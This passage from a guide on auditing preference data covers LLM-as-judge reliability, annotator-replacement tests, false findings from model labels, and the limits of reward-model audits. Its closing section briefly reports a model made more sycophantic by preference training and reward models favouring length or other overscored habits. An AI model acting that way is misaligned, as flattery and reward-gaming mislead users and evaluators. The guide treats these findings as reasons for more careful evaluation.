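A judge can rank a less accurate dataset above a more accurate one. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs. Dataset A has the right label on those 80 and five more, and dataset B has it on those 80 and 15 more. The judge agrees with A on 95 pairs, the 80 that both label correctly and the 15 that both get wrong, but agrees with B on only 85. It therefore ranks A first, although A has 85 right labels and B has 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever a judge compares classifiers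 that are right on every item it gets right and differ only on the rest. Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, but the order of ten leading models from mid-2024 changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of a set of exam questions correctly, served as the answer key.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

The corrections above estimate how many labels are right. A developer may want to know something else, whether a particular judge is good enough to take an annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

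1. Set one annotator aside and compare that person's label with the others' labels on each item.
2. Compare the model's label with the same people's labels.
3. Count the items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and those on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
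5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as the person on 78, and the person does at least as well as the model on 84. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, because their work is expensive, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 0.2, the model passes because 78% is significantly above the threshold of 64%. With 0.1, the threshold rises to 74%, and the model fails because 78% isn't significantly above that with only 100 items. A developer should therefore set ε before seeing the data and report it with the result.

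Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the one closest to preference labelling. None of the six won against any of MT-Bench's three experts on the full dataset with a plain prompt, although GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and each had labelled about 82 items. It is hard for any model to pass when people disagree this much, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4o was worse than an expert, only that the evidence wasn't good enough to justify replacing one.

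The test compares the model with each annotator on the items that person labelled, so it suits a small team better than a project like HelpSteer3, with thousands of annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for the same annotators to label many items. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and, for each item, three human labels. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of annotators. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.5, the test must rule out a drop below 0.45.

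Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the default prompt passed the audit in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%). Results depended more on the task than on the model, so passing on one kind of pair is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Models that passed with 300 items often also passed with about 100.

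A developer who wants a judge to label a whole dataset should be cautious about either test, because both compare a model with one annotator among several. Replacing one person in three leaves two people whose errors may differ from the model's, but a judge that labels millions of pairs alone repeats its errors throughout. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels chosen from a fixed list, the ideal judge under their test always picks the majority label. A judge that never reflects a minority preference could therefore get a perfect score. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group of annotators when the aim is to represent different views. This requires enough labels from each group.

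### Wrong conclusions from mostly right labels

Auditors often want to compare groups of pairs as well as estimate a single rate. They might test whether the filter made longer responses win more often, or whether flipped labels are a bigger problem in medicine than in code. If a model supplies the labels for these comparisons, a modest error rate can produce a false finding.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured this risk in social science. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published studies, such as identifying a text's political ideology. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Models with at least 70 billion parameters led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest models in about half. In most of these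 errors, the analysis missed a real difference.

The risk approached 70% for results near the usual significance threshold. A two-point difference between filters could easily be that close to the threshold. The model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk, and the prompt's wording explained even less. The risk was also no lower on tasks where people agreed more with each other, so an auditor can't assume that a clear task makes a model's labels safe to analyse.

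Someone looking for a particular result can find it by changing the model or prompt. By choosing among several models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. A developer who tries several judge models and reports only the highest approval rate could mislead readers in the same way, even unintentionally. The simplest protection is to choose the judge, prompt and comparison before the audit and report every version tried.

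Small human samples prevented false discoveries better than large mixed ones. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the tests found a difference that wasn't there, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correction. Corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false discoveries to the intended level, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points, probably partly because accounting for the model's mistakes widens the margin of error. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%.

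These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks didn't include choosing between two responses, so the percentages may not apply to preference data. The statistical problem still applies, because a judge whose errors differ between two groups will create an apparent difference between them or hide a real one.

### What correct labels don't guarantee

Even a perfect audit score wouldn't show that a model trained on the data will behave well. If a dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs and the better response happens to be longer in 900 of them, a reward model that always prefers the longer response would match 90% of the labels. An auditor checking each pair would find no mistakes, because the fault is in which pairs the dataset contains. Similarly, Olmo 3's preference pairs looked neutral but made the model more sycophantic.

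Testing a reward model directly shows more about its behaviour than auditing its training data. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models' choices with people's on a private test set held out of training. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1.7-billion-parameter version reached only 71.0%, although both learned from the same 26 million curated pairs, so an audit of those pairs could not have shown the difference between them. Liu and colleagues don't report the size of this test set either.

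Training with a high-scoring reward model does not always improve a language model. Liu and colleagues used one of their older reward models, which scores 93.1 on RewardBench, to train two language models. On four chat benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 40.0 to 45.9, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 33.2 to 31.6. Both were trained with the same reward model, built from the same labels, so no audit of either the labels or the reward model could have shown which language model would get worse.

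An audit of the dataset can miss problems that emerge during training, because reinforcement learning produces responses that weren't in the dataset. Training reinforces whatever habits raise the language model's score, including any that the reward model scores too highly and that were too rare among the original pairs for an auditor to notice. To find such problems, people have to compare the finished model's responses with those of a second model trained in the same way on the uncurated labels. They should judge the responses without knowing which model wrote them, using prompts that weren't part of curation or training.
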